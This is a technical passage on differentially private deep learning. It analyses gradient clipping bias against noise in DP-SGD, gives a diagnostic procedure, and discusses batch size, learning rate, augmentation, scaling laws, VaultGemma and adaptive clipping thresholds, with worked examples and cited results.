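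To see whether real gradients are symmetric, they trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with C = 1 and σ = 1.1, and projected the per-example gradients onto random two-dimensional planes. The projected gradients were lopsided before training and became more symmetric as training went on. The cosines between individual gradients and the true gradient were also spread roughly evenly around zero, so a large share of the examples had gradients that pointed against the average. These results support their explanation, but the projections are weak evidence because random two-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data tend to look bell-shaped whatever the data's original shape.

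One proposed correction for lopsided gradients is to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation k to each per-example gradient before clipping it. This blurs the asymmetry, and the bound on the bias falls as 1/k². The correction brought DP-SGD to the optimum on both small examples and on a ten-dimensional problem. The guarantee is of little use for a large network, because it is multiplied by the probability that the extra noise vector is shorter than C/4. With d parameters, that vector has length about k√d, so with 2.7 million parameters it exceeds C/4 once k is above about 0.00015C.

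### The bias that tuning cannot remove

Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, drop the symmetry assumption. They assume only that the per-example gradients have variance at most s², meaning that their average squared distance from the true gradient is no more than s². They then bound the squared length of the gradient at the best point that DP-SGD reaches, and one term of the bound is

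min(s², s⁴/C²)

Ignoring constants, the gradient that clipping can leave has length at most about s or s²/C, whichever is smaller. If C is below s, the model may stop where the gradient's length is still about s, and lowering C further does not make this worst case any worse. If C is above s, doubling C halves the limit. With s = 5, for instance, a threshold of 1 could leave a gradient of length about 5, and a threshold of 10 could leave one of about 2.5. At a given noise level, a smaller learning rate combined with enough steps shrinks every other term in the bound, and a larger batch shrinks the sampling error, but neither affects this term.

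Koloskova and colleagues also prove that the term is unavoidable, by constructing problems on which clipped SGD does this badly. In one of them, about 6.7% of the examples pull x towards −4 and the rest pull it towards 0, which gives s = 1. The loss is lowest at x = −0.27. With C = 1, clipping cuts the minority's pull to about a quarter and the model stops at −0.07, where the true gradient still has length 0.2. Real data can have this structure. They cite measurements by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which underrepresented classes had longer gradients. Clipping then harms those classes the most, which may not be visible in the overall accuracy.

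The lower bound describes the worst problem with a given variance, so it is compatible with the near-symmetric gradients that Chen and colleagues saw. It also doesn't require unusual assumptions about the data. Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* for gradients with heavy tails, where very long gradients are more common. They found that with a fixed clipping threshold, training converges only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, and the size of that neighbourhood trades off against the privacy noise.

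Reducing clipping bias and measuring the change in accuracy gives an indirect estimate of how much accuracy a real network loses to the bias at moderate budgets. *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues, 2026) changes the shape of the clipping region to lower a bound on the bias while keeping the total noise variance the same. Across nine image and text tasks at ε between 2 and 8, this raised accuracy over DP-SGD by 0.06 to 1.3 points, and by half a point or less in eight of them. The method removes only part of the bias, so the bias may lower accuracy by more than these gains, but the results are not evidence that it was the main obstacle at those budgets.

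### Which one does the damage at small ε

The case for blaming noise rests on how noise and clipping bias depend on ε. The noise multiplier σ grows almost in proportion to 1/ε, as in the worked example above. The convergence bound of Chen and colleagues has a noise term proportional to √d/(nε) and a bias term that does not contain ε. If the gradients stayed the same as ε shrank, noise would always be the larger problem at a small enough budget.

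Others give clipping a larger role. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) cites a growing body of work showing that clipping bias can dominate training even when the privacy accounting is correct. Watson, Gan and colleagues ran the most direct experiment in *Inference and Interference* (2023), testing the two operations separately. They trained a ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 at the settings of an ε = 1 run. One version added noise with σ = 2.4 and left the gradients unclipped. Another clipped at C = 1 and added no noise. The noisy version reached the same final test accuracy as plain SGD, and the clipped version fell well short.

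At their DP-SGD batch size of 1,024, the noise vector has a length of about 7.8, nearly eight times the longest possible average of clipped gradients. Noise of that length need not stop learning. They attribute SGD's lack of any accuracy loss to an unclipped model's ability to recover. When noise pushes the parameters up the side of a valley in the loss, the gradient there is longer, so the next steps bring them back. With clipping, the gradient cannot grow to match the displacement.

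Suppose the loss is x²/2, noise has pushed x to 10, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each unclipped step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the minimum, so x is below 5 after seven steps. With gradients clipped to norm C = 1, each step moves x by only 0.1, and the same recovery takes fifty steps. Koloskova and colleagues describe the same limit in their analysis without sampling noise, where a clipped step with learning rate η moves the model at most ηC, so a model far from the optimum needs a number of steps proportional to its distance.

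Three further experiments by Watson and colleagues fit this account, though they also show noise starting the trouble:

- They took five steps on a single batch of 128 images from the initial parameters. Clipping and noise each slowed the fall in loss, and the two together did much worse than either alone.
- They moved a trained model 15 units in each of 100 random directions, and the loss rose steeply. Between two SGD solutions trained from the same early model, the loss stayed almost flat. A random push therefore nearly always leads uphill.
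- They switched methods partway through training, at an ε of about 7. Models that finished with DP-SGD ended with a high loss even if they had started with SGD, and models that finished with SGD ended with a low one. DP-SGD's trouble was therefore in staying at a good solution as well as in finding one.

They also measure how far clipping can turn the update away from the true gradient. Let R be the variance of the per-example gradients divided by the squared length of their average. If every gradient is longer than C, the component of the clipped average along the true gradient is at least C(1 − R/2), so the update points the right way whenever R is below 2. In the cancelling example at x = 2, the gradients are 5 and −1, the variance is 9 and the squared average is 4. R is therefore 2.25, too large for the bound to guarantee the right direction, and the clipped average is zero. R tends to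 grow late in training, because the average gradient shrinks towards zero while individual gradients need not.

#### The pruning result

Watson and colleagues tested pruning, a remedy that follows from this. They trained the network for 20 passes, removed the smallest-magnitude weights in each layer, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and then trained the pruned network with DP-SGD. This improved test accuracy by around 23% at ε = 1, and a pruning proportion of 0.7 worked best. Pruning also reduced the damage with clipping alone. With noise alone, it sped up training but did not raise the final accuracy.

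The 23% is not a private result, because the first training stage used the CIFAR-10 images without protection and they influenced the choice of weights. Choosing the weights with only 5% of CIFAR-10 also improved accuracy, but those 2,500 images lose their privacy guarantee. Choosing them with CIFAR-100 helped too, and keeps the guarantee if CIFAR-100 counts as public. Pruning does not prove that clipping was the only problem, because removing parameters also reduces the total noise. The noise-only run had already matched SGD, so it had no lost accuracy for pruning to recover.

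#### What the separate runs leave open

The noise-only run is not differentially private, because its noise is scaled for gradients of length at most 1 while its unclipped gradients can be far longer. Leaving gradients of length 10 unclipped with the same privacy guarantee would require C = 10 and ten times the noise. The experiment shows that the noise is tolerable when gradients can grow, but no choice of C allows that growth without more noise.

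Watson and colleagues also compared the runs at the same learning rate. Clipping shortens the update, and a higher learning rate can make up for that when there is no noise, so some of the accuracy loss they measured may come from steps that were too short rather than from bias. They also tested no ε below 1. By the scaling in the worked example, ε = 0.1 needs a σ roughly eight times larger, and it is untested whether even unclipped SGD would still train well with that much noise.

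#### Bias that grows as ε falls

The argument that bias does not depend on ε holds only if the gradients do not change, and more recent measurements suggest that they do. In *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a variant of DP-SGD that reweights the layers, and found that the length of the bias increased as ε decreased. They attribute this to the noise pushing more gradients over the fixed threshold. Watson and colleagues likewise found longer gradients under DP-SGD than under SGD throughout training.

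Meng and colleagues' evidence comes from fairly large budgets. Their default was ε = 8, and at ε = 3 training collapsed with numerical errors. Their settings probably caused the collapse, since other networks train at far smaller budgets, including Bao and Bindschaedler's baseline at ε = 0.1. Meng and colleagues list one learning rate for this dataset, although the best learning rate falls as ε does. The link between noise and bias is plausible at ε = 1 and below, but they did not measure it there.

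Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, provide indirect evidence that noise alone does not cause the damage at smaller budgets. According to existing theory, stronger privacy should favour a smaller C, because a smaller C limits the noise. The researchers fine-tuned a small pretrained image model on SUN397, a set of about 87,000 photographs of scenes, and retuned the learning rate and batch size for every threshold. The best threshold was larger at the smaller ε, which they trace to changes in the distribution of the gradients.

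So the two explanations describe parts of one process. Noise moves the model to places where gradients are longer, clipping removes more of them, and the model recovers more slowly before noise moves it again. Because the effects interact, no single number gives each one's share of the damage. Suppose plain SGD reaches 80% accuracy, clipping alone 74%, noise alone 78% and both together 55%. Compared with plain SGD, clipping alone lowers accuracy by 6 points and noise alone by 2. Compared with DP-SGD, removing clipping raises accuracy by 23 points and removing noise raises it by 19. The damage attributed to each therefore depends on which run is the baseline.

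### A diagnostic procedure

The following procedure separates the causes well enough to choose a remedy.

1. Fix the intended dataset size, batch size B, number of steps T and threshold C, and compute σ for the target budget.
2. Train four versions of the model: plain SGD, clipping only, noise only and both. For the noise-only version, leave the gradients unclipped and add noise with standard deviation σC to their sum, exactly as the private run would.
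3. Tune the learning rate separately for each version. Without this step, an update that is merely too short looks like bias.
4. In the clipping-only and combined versions, log the fraction of examples whose gradient is longer than C.
5. At the same points, take a fixed sample of a few thousand examples, and compute the cosine between their average clipped gradient and their average true gradient, as well as the length of both averages.

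For the toy batch of three examples in the first section, the logs would show that 67% were clipped and that the cosine was 0.87, even though clipping gave one of the two coordinates the wrong sign.

The cosine must be computed from the clipped average before noise is added. With the noise included, it mostly reflects the number of parameters. In the worked example, it could not exceed 0.16 at ε = 1 or 0.02 at ε = 0.1, however well the clipped gradient was aligned. The lengths are also necessary because the cosine does not show when an update has almost vanished. In the cancelling example, the clipped average is zero, so the cosine is undefined.

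| Runs | Logs | Likely cause | First thing to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping only matches SGD; noise only and both fall short | Cosine near 1 | Noise | More data, less noise per step or fewer trained parameters |
| Clipping only falls short at SGD's learning rate and catches up at a higher one | Cosine near 1, clipped average short | Short steps | Learning rate |
| Clipping only falls short at every learning rate | Cosine low, or clipped average close to zero | Clipping bias | A larger C, or a model with more even gradients |
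| Clipping only and noise only both come close to SGD; together they fall far short | More gradients over C in the combined run than with clipping only | Noise lengthening the gradients, with clipping slowing recovery | A lower learning rate, then a larger C |

Clipping a high fraction of gradients is not a fault by itself. Watson and colleagues observed that most per-example gradients exceed the clipping threshold C throughout DP-SGD training at standard settings. If all of them do, raising C slightly multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate. Raising C changes the direction of the update only once some gradients fall below it.

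The cosine does not predict accuracy on its own either. *From Gradient Clipping to Structural Refinement* (2026) compared several clipping methods for medical image segmentation and found cosines concentrated near 1 for all of them, but the methods with better alignment did not reliably segment better. Those experiments used ε = 200, where there is hardly any noise, so they are weak evidence about small budgets. Still, they are a good reason to treat the accuracies of the four runs as the main evidence and use the logs to explain them.

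### What the diagnostics cost in privacy

These diagnostics use the private data. The plain, clipping-only and noise-only runs have no meaningful privacy guarantee, and the cosine is computed from gradients without noise. Publishing the results, or using them to choose settings for the final model, reveals information about the training records that the stated ε does not cover. The combined run is private, but its privacy budget adds to that of the final run.

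The simplest way around this is to run everything on similar public data, such as CIFAR-100 in place of CIFAR-10. The public set should have the same number of examples as the private one, so that the sampling rate and σ match. The gradients will differ somewhat, so the result is only a rough guide to which cause dominates on the private task.

The fraction of gradients clipped is the exception, because releasing it privately uses little of the privacy budget. Adding or removing one example changes the number of clipped gradients in a batch by at most 1. In the worked example at ε = 1, one could add noise with a standard deviation of 151 to that count at every step and keep the same total budget by raising σ from 15.1 to about 15.2. The count would be off by about 4% of the batch at each step, and averaging over ten steps would reduce the error to just over 1%. No similar method works for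 the cosine, because a single very long gradient can turn the true average in any direction.

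## Choosing batch size, training length, learning rate and augmentation

When the diagnostic runs suggest that the problem is noise or steps that are too short, the training settings are the easiest thing to change. Defaults for non-private training work badly for DP-SGD, and settings tuned at ε = 8 rarely work well at ε = 1 or 0.1.

### Batch size

For several years most DP-SGD runs used small batches, because sampling a smaller fraction q of the data at each step strengthens the privacy guarantee. Dörmann, Frisk and colleagues (2021), in *Not all noise is accounted equally*, observed that well-known earlier results had kept q at about 0.04 or below. They raised q to between 0.14 and 0.20, increased the noise multiplier σ to match, and kept the network designs behind the previous best results. On CIFAR-10 they reached 66.2% accuracy at ε = 4.21, while the previous record needed ε = 7.53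 for the same accuracy. At ε = 7.42 they reached 70.1%, though Bao and Bindschaedler got 68.88% when they reran that experiment. Near ε = 1 they tested only easier datasets, reaching 97.0% on MNIST and 83.7% on Fashion-MNIST.

In their explanation, each step contains both the Gaussian noise that DP-SGD adds and sampling noise, which comes from using a random batch instead of all the data. They argue that both affect training in the same way, but that only the Gaussian noise counts in the privacy accounting. A larger batch has less sampling noise, so more of the total noise counts towards privacy.

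The arithmetic only partly supports this. For a fixed number of passes over the data, Dörmann and colleagues found that σ must grow roughly as √q. The added noise in the average gradient, σC/B, therefore shrinks as 1/√B. Sampling noise does too, apart from a correction that matters only when a batch holds a large share of the dataset. Their ratio hardly changes, so most of the gain probably has another cause.

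Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, offer a better candidate. They summarise a whole run by one signal-to-noise ratio, r, whose inverse they call the total amount of noise (TAN):

r² = q²T / (2σ²)

This ratio compares what one example with a gradient of length C contributes over the run with the noise that builds up, and it equals the short Gaussian formula, μ ≈ q√T/σ, divided by √2. The privacy budget then depends on r and δ alone:

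ε ≈ r² + 2r√(ln(1/δ))

This approximation gives 1.3 for the worked example at ε = 1, so it is useful for mental arithmetic but not for reporting. It implies, for instance, that doubling the batch size and taking a quarter of the steps leaves ε unchanged.

The approximation holds only when σ is above about 2. Below that, ε rises steeply at the same r, which Sander and colleagues call a privacy wall. Batch size then no longer cancels as it did in the earlier calculation, and large batches help because they raise σ. The batch size needed depends strongly on ε. With 200 passes over 50,000 images, σ reaches 2 at a batch of about 2,500 images for ε = 8, about 60 for ε = 1, and about one for ε = 0.1.

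The same pattern appears if the number of steps stays fixed and only the batch grows. The noise per parameter in the average gradient, σC/B, then falls towards a lower limit of C√T/(μn). The table shows the noise as a multiple of that limit, using the Gaussian formula from the worked example with T = 2,440. The formula underestimates the noise when σ is below about 1, so the true figure in the top left is higher.

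| Batch size | Passes over the data | ε = 8 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12.5 | 3.4 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 50 | 1.44 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 200 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At ε = 8, a batch of 4,096 is well worth the extra computation. At ε = 1, a batch of 1,024 gives nearly all the benefit, and at ε = 0.1, 256 is more than enough. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a consistent rule of thumb, that returns from a larger batch start to diminish at around n√(ε/T). In this example, that is about 2,900 images at ε = 8, 1,000 at ε = 1 and 320 at ε = 0.1.

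A larger batch can also lower accuracy even when the added noise stays the same. Sander and colleagues varied B while keeping T and the noise per step, σ/B, fixed. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed, but on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, it fell steadily as the batch grew.

Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD*, repeated the ImageNet experiment without clipping. Small batches still did better, even though the added noise had a larger norm than the gradients, so clipping alone can't be the cause. They attribute large batches' lower accuracy to the missing random variation between batches (sampling noise), which in ordinary training steers a network towards solutions that work better on new data. This counts against the claim by Dörmann and colleagues that added noise can replace sampling noise. Their evidence was one experiment, in which training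 on the full dataset with added noise generalised as well as ordinary SGD.

### Training length

Without privacy, extra training steps usually just take more time. Under a fixed privacy budget, they also make every step noisier, because σ grows roughly with √T. This includes the early steps, when the model learns the most. The earlier calculation, in which the number of steps cancels out, assumes that the gradient keeps the same length and direction. In practice, gradients shrink and change direction as the model improves, so late steps add noise but little signal.

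De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, found that each batch size has a best number of steps. Sander and colleagues compared combinations of batch size and step count on ImageNet with a 50-layer network. They held σ at 2.5 and r constant, so doubling the batch size meant taking a quarter of the steps, and they scaled the learning rate inversely to the number of steps. At ε = 8, accuracy was 36.1% after 72,000 steps with a batch of 16,384 and 39.2% after 18,000 steps with a batch of 32,768, although the second run processed half as many images.

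Training can be too short as well as too long. In small-scale simulations of the same search, compared with training for 72,000 steps, 18,000 steps gained 1.3 points, 288,000 steps lost 1.9, and 9,000 steps lost 6.2.

Those simulations are useful in their own right because one full run took four days on 32 A100 GPUs. The method has three steps.

1. Choose the intended B, σ and T for the real run.
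2. Divide B and σ by the same number and keep T. A batch of 16,384 with σ = 2.5 becomes a batch of 128 with σ ≈ 0.02. The added noise in each step is the same, and each step costs 128 times less.
3. Tune everything else at the small scale, then launch one run at full size.

The best settings were the same at batch sizes of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. Using them in the full run raised accuracy to the 36.1% above, compared with 30.2% for the team's reproduction of the previous best method. However, a run with σ ≈ 0.02 has no meaningful privacy guarantee, so, like the diagnostic runs, it should use a public dataset similar to the private one.

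At a very small budget, the small run can serve as the private run. In the worked example, ε = 0.1 needs σ = 124 at a batch size of 4,096. Dividing both by 32 gives a batch size of 128 and σ = 3.9, which is still above the wall. By the Gaussian formula, μ rises only from 0.0325 to 0.033, so the guarantee is almost the same and the large run may be unnecessary. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, but it is easy to test. Using the small batch would also make repeated runs on a public stand-in practical.

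McKenna and colleagues found that as ε shrinks, the best settings for language models shift slightly but consistently toward fewer steps, a larger batch and a smaller model. They also found that many combinations came within 1% of the lowest loss, so a rough choice is usually good enough if it is made for the specific privacy budget.

### Learning rate and optimiser

The learning rate is the setting most likely to ruin a run when ε changes. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues compared two approaches: tuning all the settings at one ε and reusing them at the others, or retuning them at each ε.

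They compared DP-SGD with DP-SignSGD, which moves each parameter up or down by exactly the learning rate, depending on the sign of its noisy gradient. Hardly anyone uses DP-SignSGD in practice, but it behaved like DP-Adam, the private version of the Adam optimiser, in their experiments and is much easier to analyse.

With fixed settings, the error that remains because of noise grows as 1/ε for DP-SignSGD, compared with 1/ε² for DP-SGD, so going from ε = 1 to ε = 0.1 multiplies it by 10 instead of 100. In DP-SGD, ten times the noise makes the random part of each step ten times larger. DP-SignSGD never moves a parameter by more than the learning rate in one step, so extra noise makes the direction less reliable instead. If the signal in one parameter is m and the noise has a much larger standard deviation s, the average sign is only about 0.8·m/s. Progress per step is therefore roughly proportional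 to ε, and a short run may end before the error has fallen as far as the noise level allows.

With tuning at each ε, the advantage disappears. The bound on the remaining error then grows as 1/ε for both methods, and in their experiments DP-SGD, DP-SignSGD and DP-Adam performed about equally well, even at small ε. The best learning rate of DP-SignSGD does not depend on ε. When privacy noise dominates, the best rate for DP-SGD is proportional to

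εn / (CT)

When ε is cut from 8 to 0.1, the old learning rate may be 80 times too large. Keeping it can make the run diverge, as DP-SGD did at small ε in the experiments with fixed settings, and the poor result would look like an unavoidable loss of accuracy from privacy. The formula gives a starting point for the new search, which is the old rate multiplied by the ratio of the new ε to the old and adjusted for any change in n, C or T. Sander and colleagues adjusted for T when they raised the rate from 8 to 32 for a run with a quarter of the steps.

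The range of learning rates searched also matters, and a best rate at the edge of the range is a sign to extend it. In the first search by Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues, DP-SGD fell far behind the other methods at small ε. By the formula, the best rate should have kept shrinking, but it stopped because the list of candidate rates did not go low enough. With a wider list, DP-SGD matched the other methods. They suggest that the same mistake explains earlier reports that DP-SGD deteriorates faster than adaptive methods.

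They also derive a threshold, ε*, below which DP-SignSGD beats DP-SGD with fixed settings. The threshold is a poor guide for choosing an optimiser because the formula compares the two at the same learning rate, which nobody would use for both, and assumes that no gradient is clipped. In the worked example with little sampling noise, ε* is about 0.003.

Most of these experiments are logistic regressions on text, which are much simpler than deep networks, but results from larger models are compatible with them. Sander and colleagues tried DP-Adam on ImageNet and got their best results from plain DP-SGD with a constant learning rate. McKenna and colleagues, who used DP-Adam throughout, found that the best learning rate fell only gradually as they added noise. DP-Adam is the safer choice at a new privacy budget when only a few tuning runs are possible, but the choice of optimizer matters little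 with a proper search.

### Averaging augmented copies of each example

Image classifiers usually train on altered copies of images, such as flipped or cropped versions. Adding these copies to the dataset as separate examples breaks DP-SGD's accounting. With K copies of an image, one person's record can affect K gradients in the sum, so the noise has to be K times as large to hide that record's effect.

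De and colleagues avoid this with augmentation multiplicity. For each image in the batch, they compute the gradients of K altered copies, average them, and then clip the average to length C. The image still contributes one vector no longer than C, so the sensitivity, the noise and ε are unchanged. This requires K times as many gradient computations.

Averaging before clipping also keeps more of the gradient component that the copies share. Suppose C = 1 and two copies have gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4). Their average is (3, 0), which clips to (1, 0). Clipping each copy first gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), whose average is only (0.6, 0).

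De and colleagues combined this with large batches, normalisation layers that do not mix examples, and a final model that averages the parameters from many steps. They chose techniques that help an ordinary network reach high training accuracy in fewer steps, and usually left out regularisation, which limits overfitting. Training from scratch on CIFAR-10, they reached 81.4% at ε = 8, compared with a previous best published result of 71.7% at a similar budget. At ε = 4, 2 and 1 they reached 73.5%, 65.9% and 56.8%. They beat earlier published results only at ε of 3 and above.

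Accuracy stops improving beyond about 16 augmented copies of each image. *DP-Mix* (Bao, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2023) reports 78.8% with 16 copies and 78.6% with 36, at ε = 8. The paper also tested mixup, which blends two training images and their labels. Ordinary mixup doubles the sensitivity, because each image appears both alone and in a blend. On pairs of images at ε = 8, it reached 50.1% accuracy, against 72.5% for plain DP-SGD.

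DP-Mix blends altered copies of the same image. It makes 16 copies, blends random pairs of them to make about 16 more, averages the gradients of all the copies and blends, and clips the average once. Each clipped gradient depends on only one person's image, so the privacy guarantee stays the same. Compared with augmentation multiplicity alone, DP-Mix raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.7% to 79.8% at ε = 8, and from 56.8% to 57.2% at ε = 1. The gain at ε = 1 is no larger than the standard deviation between runs.

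Bao and Bindschaedler reran both methods at smaller budgets, alongside the plain DP-SGD baseline from the first section. All figures are test accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

| ε | Baseline | Augmentation multiplicity | Gain in points | DP-Mix | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.68% | 77.79% | 6.11 | 78.49% | 6.81 |
| 1 | 52.75% | 56.06% | 3.31 | 57.24% | 4.49 |
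| 0.5 | 47.00% | 48.98% | 1.98 | 49.14% | 2.14 |
| 0.1 | 32.19% | 32.42% | 0.23 | 32.57% | 0.38 |

The gain from augmentation halves by ε = 1 and is gone by ε = 0.1, where the standard deviations are above one point. A likely reason is that augmentation mainly helps networks that would otherwise overfit. A network with 32% accuracy has barely learned anything from its training images, and noise limits its accuracy.

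As with the baseline, settings chosen for ε = 8 may have lowered accuracy at very small budgets, and a shorter run with a lower learning rate might give augmentation more room to help. But there is no evidence yet that using 16 times the computation per image improves accuracy when training from scratch at ε = 0.1.

### More data and more computation

Better settings help a run make the most of its data and privacy budget. More data improves the trade-off between privacy and accuracy itself, because r is proportional to 1/n when B, σ and T stay fixed. Sander and colleagues kept these three settings the same and trained a network on different shares of CIFAR-10. Doubling the data from 25,000 to 50,000 images raised accuracy from 71.1% to 74.0% and lowered ε from 13.7 to 7.1.

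Adding computation helps less. McKenna and colleagues measured how much it helps by training language models with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters to fill in missing words. They trained at 18 levels of noise in the average gradient and fitted the loss as a function of model size, number of steps and noise. They then used a privacy accountant to calculate the noise required for any combination of ε, dataset size and batch size, so they could predict the best run for a given budget without training it. Their privacy guarantee protects one sequence of 512 tokens (word fragments), with one sequence per person, at δ = 10⁻⁸.

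With 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss levels off at about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. More computation then helps very little unless ε or the dataset also grows. Training without privacy showed no such limit, even at extreme scales.

Private models should also be much smaller. For 10²² operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without. A configuration close to what the rules for non-private training recommend did very badly at most budgets. A well-chosen run matched the best of the standard configurations with a fifth of the computation. All the training used batches of 1,024, and the predictions for larger batches assume that only the noise level matters. The ImageNet results above give some reason to doubt that assumption.

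Google used an updated version of these laws to plan VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports training it from scratch with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 Google TPUs, with an average batch of 517,989 sequences, and the final loss was within 1% of the prediction. The team cut the sequence length to 1,024 tokens, partly to allow larger batches.

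The noise multiplier was only 0.614, far below the wall at 2, so a larger batch would still have helped, but computation limited its size. Even so, the noise vector in one step was about 0.04 times as long as the longest possible signal, compared with 6.1 times in the CIFAR-10 example at ε = 1, where the network had several hundred times fewer parameters. The dataset of about 13 trillion tokens makes such a large batch compatible with ε = 2.

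The model still lags well behind non-private ones. Sinha and colleagues compared it with Gemma 3 1B, a recent Google model of the same size, and the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likely next sentence) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
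| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

*VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* puts the gap between private and non-private models at roughly five years of progress. It also reports a test for memorised text, which gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples. The model never continued with the original text, while every non-private Gemma model did so at a detectable rate.

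The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a whole document or person. Long documents span several sequences, and some documents appear in the training data up to seven times. For a short document with seven copies, the group privacy rule gives only a weak guarantee, with ε = 14 and δ of about 0.001.

It is unclear exactly how much of the gap comes from privacy, because Gemma 3 and VaultGemma were also trained on different data. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026) still uses VaultGemma as its reference for private pretraining. It notes that no exactly matched non-private model exists, and that private pretraining on matched data is infeasible at the scale needed for such a comparison.

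## Setting or adapting the clipping threshold

The clipping threshold C does not affect the privacy guarantee, so the privacy budget does not determine how to balance clipping bias against noise. Researchers have proposed ways to choose C, to adapt it during training, and to replace clipping with a rule that needs no threshold. Most reported gains are below one percentage point of accuracy. The larger benefit is needing fewer tuning runs on the private data.

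### What a larger threshold changes

Dividing the clipped gradient and the noise by C shows that an example with gradient g contributes g / max(C, ‖g‖) relative to the noise. The size of this contribution never grows as C rises. The toy batch from the first section, with gradients (3, 4), (0, 0.5) and (−2, 0), shows the effect on the whole sum.

| C | Clipped sum | Length of the sum divided by C | Angle from the true sum |
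|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (−0.2, 0.9) | 1.84 | 25° |
| 1 | (−0.4, 1.3) | 1.36 | 30° |
| 2 | (−0.8, 2.1) | 1.12 | 33° |
| 5 | (1, 4.5) | 0.92 | 0° |
| 10 | (1, 4.5) | 0.46 | 0° |

The signal is strongest relative to the noise at the smallest C (third column). As C increases, the angle gets slightly worse before it improves, so a small increase in C does not necessarily reduce bias. The direction is not exact until C = 5, where clipping stops, and raising C further only adds noise.

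In the CIFAR-10 worked example at ε = 1, raising C from 1 to 5 would increase the norm of the noise in one step from 6.1 to about 30, which favours a small C when the budget is small. But in fine-tuning runs by Rehn and colleagues, the best threshold was larger at the smaller ε, so neither a small nor a large C is a safe choice at small budgets without testing.

### When the threshold acts as a learning rate

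As the diagnostics section noted, changing C has the same effect as changing the learning rate when every gradient in the batch is longer than C. The DP-SGD update in that case shows why:

θ ← θ − (ηC/B) · (Σ gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖ + σξ)

where ξ is a vector of independent standard normal draws. The learning rate η and the threshold C appear only as a product, so halving one and doubling the other changes nothing.

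*Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a grid of ImageNet results for an 18-layer network, reproduced from Kurakin and colleagues. These are the runs where the product ηC equals 8.

| C | Learning rate | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 43% |
| 1 | 8 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.44% |

When the learning rate is adjusted along with C, accuracy hardly changes between C = 0.1 and C = 10. It collapses above 10, presumably because most gradients are then shorter than C, so the noise keeps growing while the signal does not. With the learning rate held at 8, accuracy is 22% at C = 0.1, 45% at C = 1 and 0.1% at C = 10. Varying C alone therefore makes accuracy seem extremely sensitive to C, although most of the effect comes from the step size.

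Adam also removes the dependence on C. It divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a factor of C cancels. Bu and colleagues used DP-Adam to fine-tune RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on film review sentiment at ε = 3. At a learning rate of 0.0005, accuracy stayed between 92.0% and 92.7% as C rose from 0.001 to 10.

This explains why many of the best results use a small fixed C, such as 0.1 for language models and 1 for ImageNet. Bu and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.1 clipped every per-example gradient at every step when they trained GPT-2 to generate text. On three sentence-classification tasks, it clipped about 20% to 60% on average, so the merging is only partial there.

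One way to test whether C matters in a given run is to multiply C by ten, divide the learning rate by ten, and compare the accuracies. If they match, C is only acting as a learning rate, and searching over the learning rate is enough. De and colleagues multiply each gradient g by min(1/C, 1/‖g‖) in their version of DP-SGD, so the best learning rate stays the same when C changes within the range where it clips every gradient.

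### Following the gradient lengths during training

Gradient lengths change as a model learns, so a clipping threshold C that suits the first steps may not suit the last ones. Several methods measure the lengths privately and adjust C to match.

#### Quantile tracking

Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, keep C near a chosen quantile γ of the lengths, usually the median (γ = 0.5). They developed the method for federated learning, where each user's device sends one update and the privacy guarantee covers all of that user's data, but it works the same way for single examples. The method adds three operations to each step.

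1. Count the gradients in the batch that are no longer than C.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_b to the count and divide by the expected batch size B, which gives the noisy fraction b̃.
3. Replace C with C · exp(−η_C(b̃ − γ)), where η_C = 0.2 sets the speed.

With B = 4,096, C = 1 and the recommended σ_b = B/20, or about 205, suppose 2,867 gradients have norm at most 1 and the noise draw is +150. Then b̃ = 3,017/4,096 = 0.737, and the new threshold is exp(−0.2 × 0.237) = 0.954. Without the noise it would have been 0.961, so the noise changes the threshold by less than 1% in this step.

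The method starts from a low C, 0.1 in the experiments, because a high initial value adds a lot of noise before the threshold can fall. Starting low does little harm because C grows tenfold in about 23 steps if it clips every gradient.

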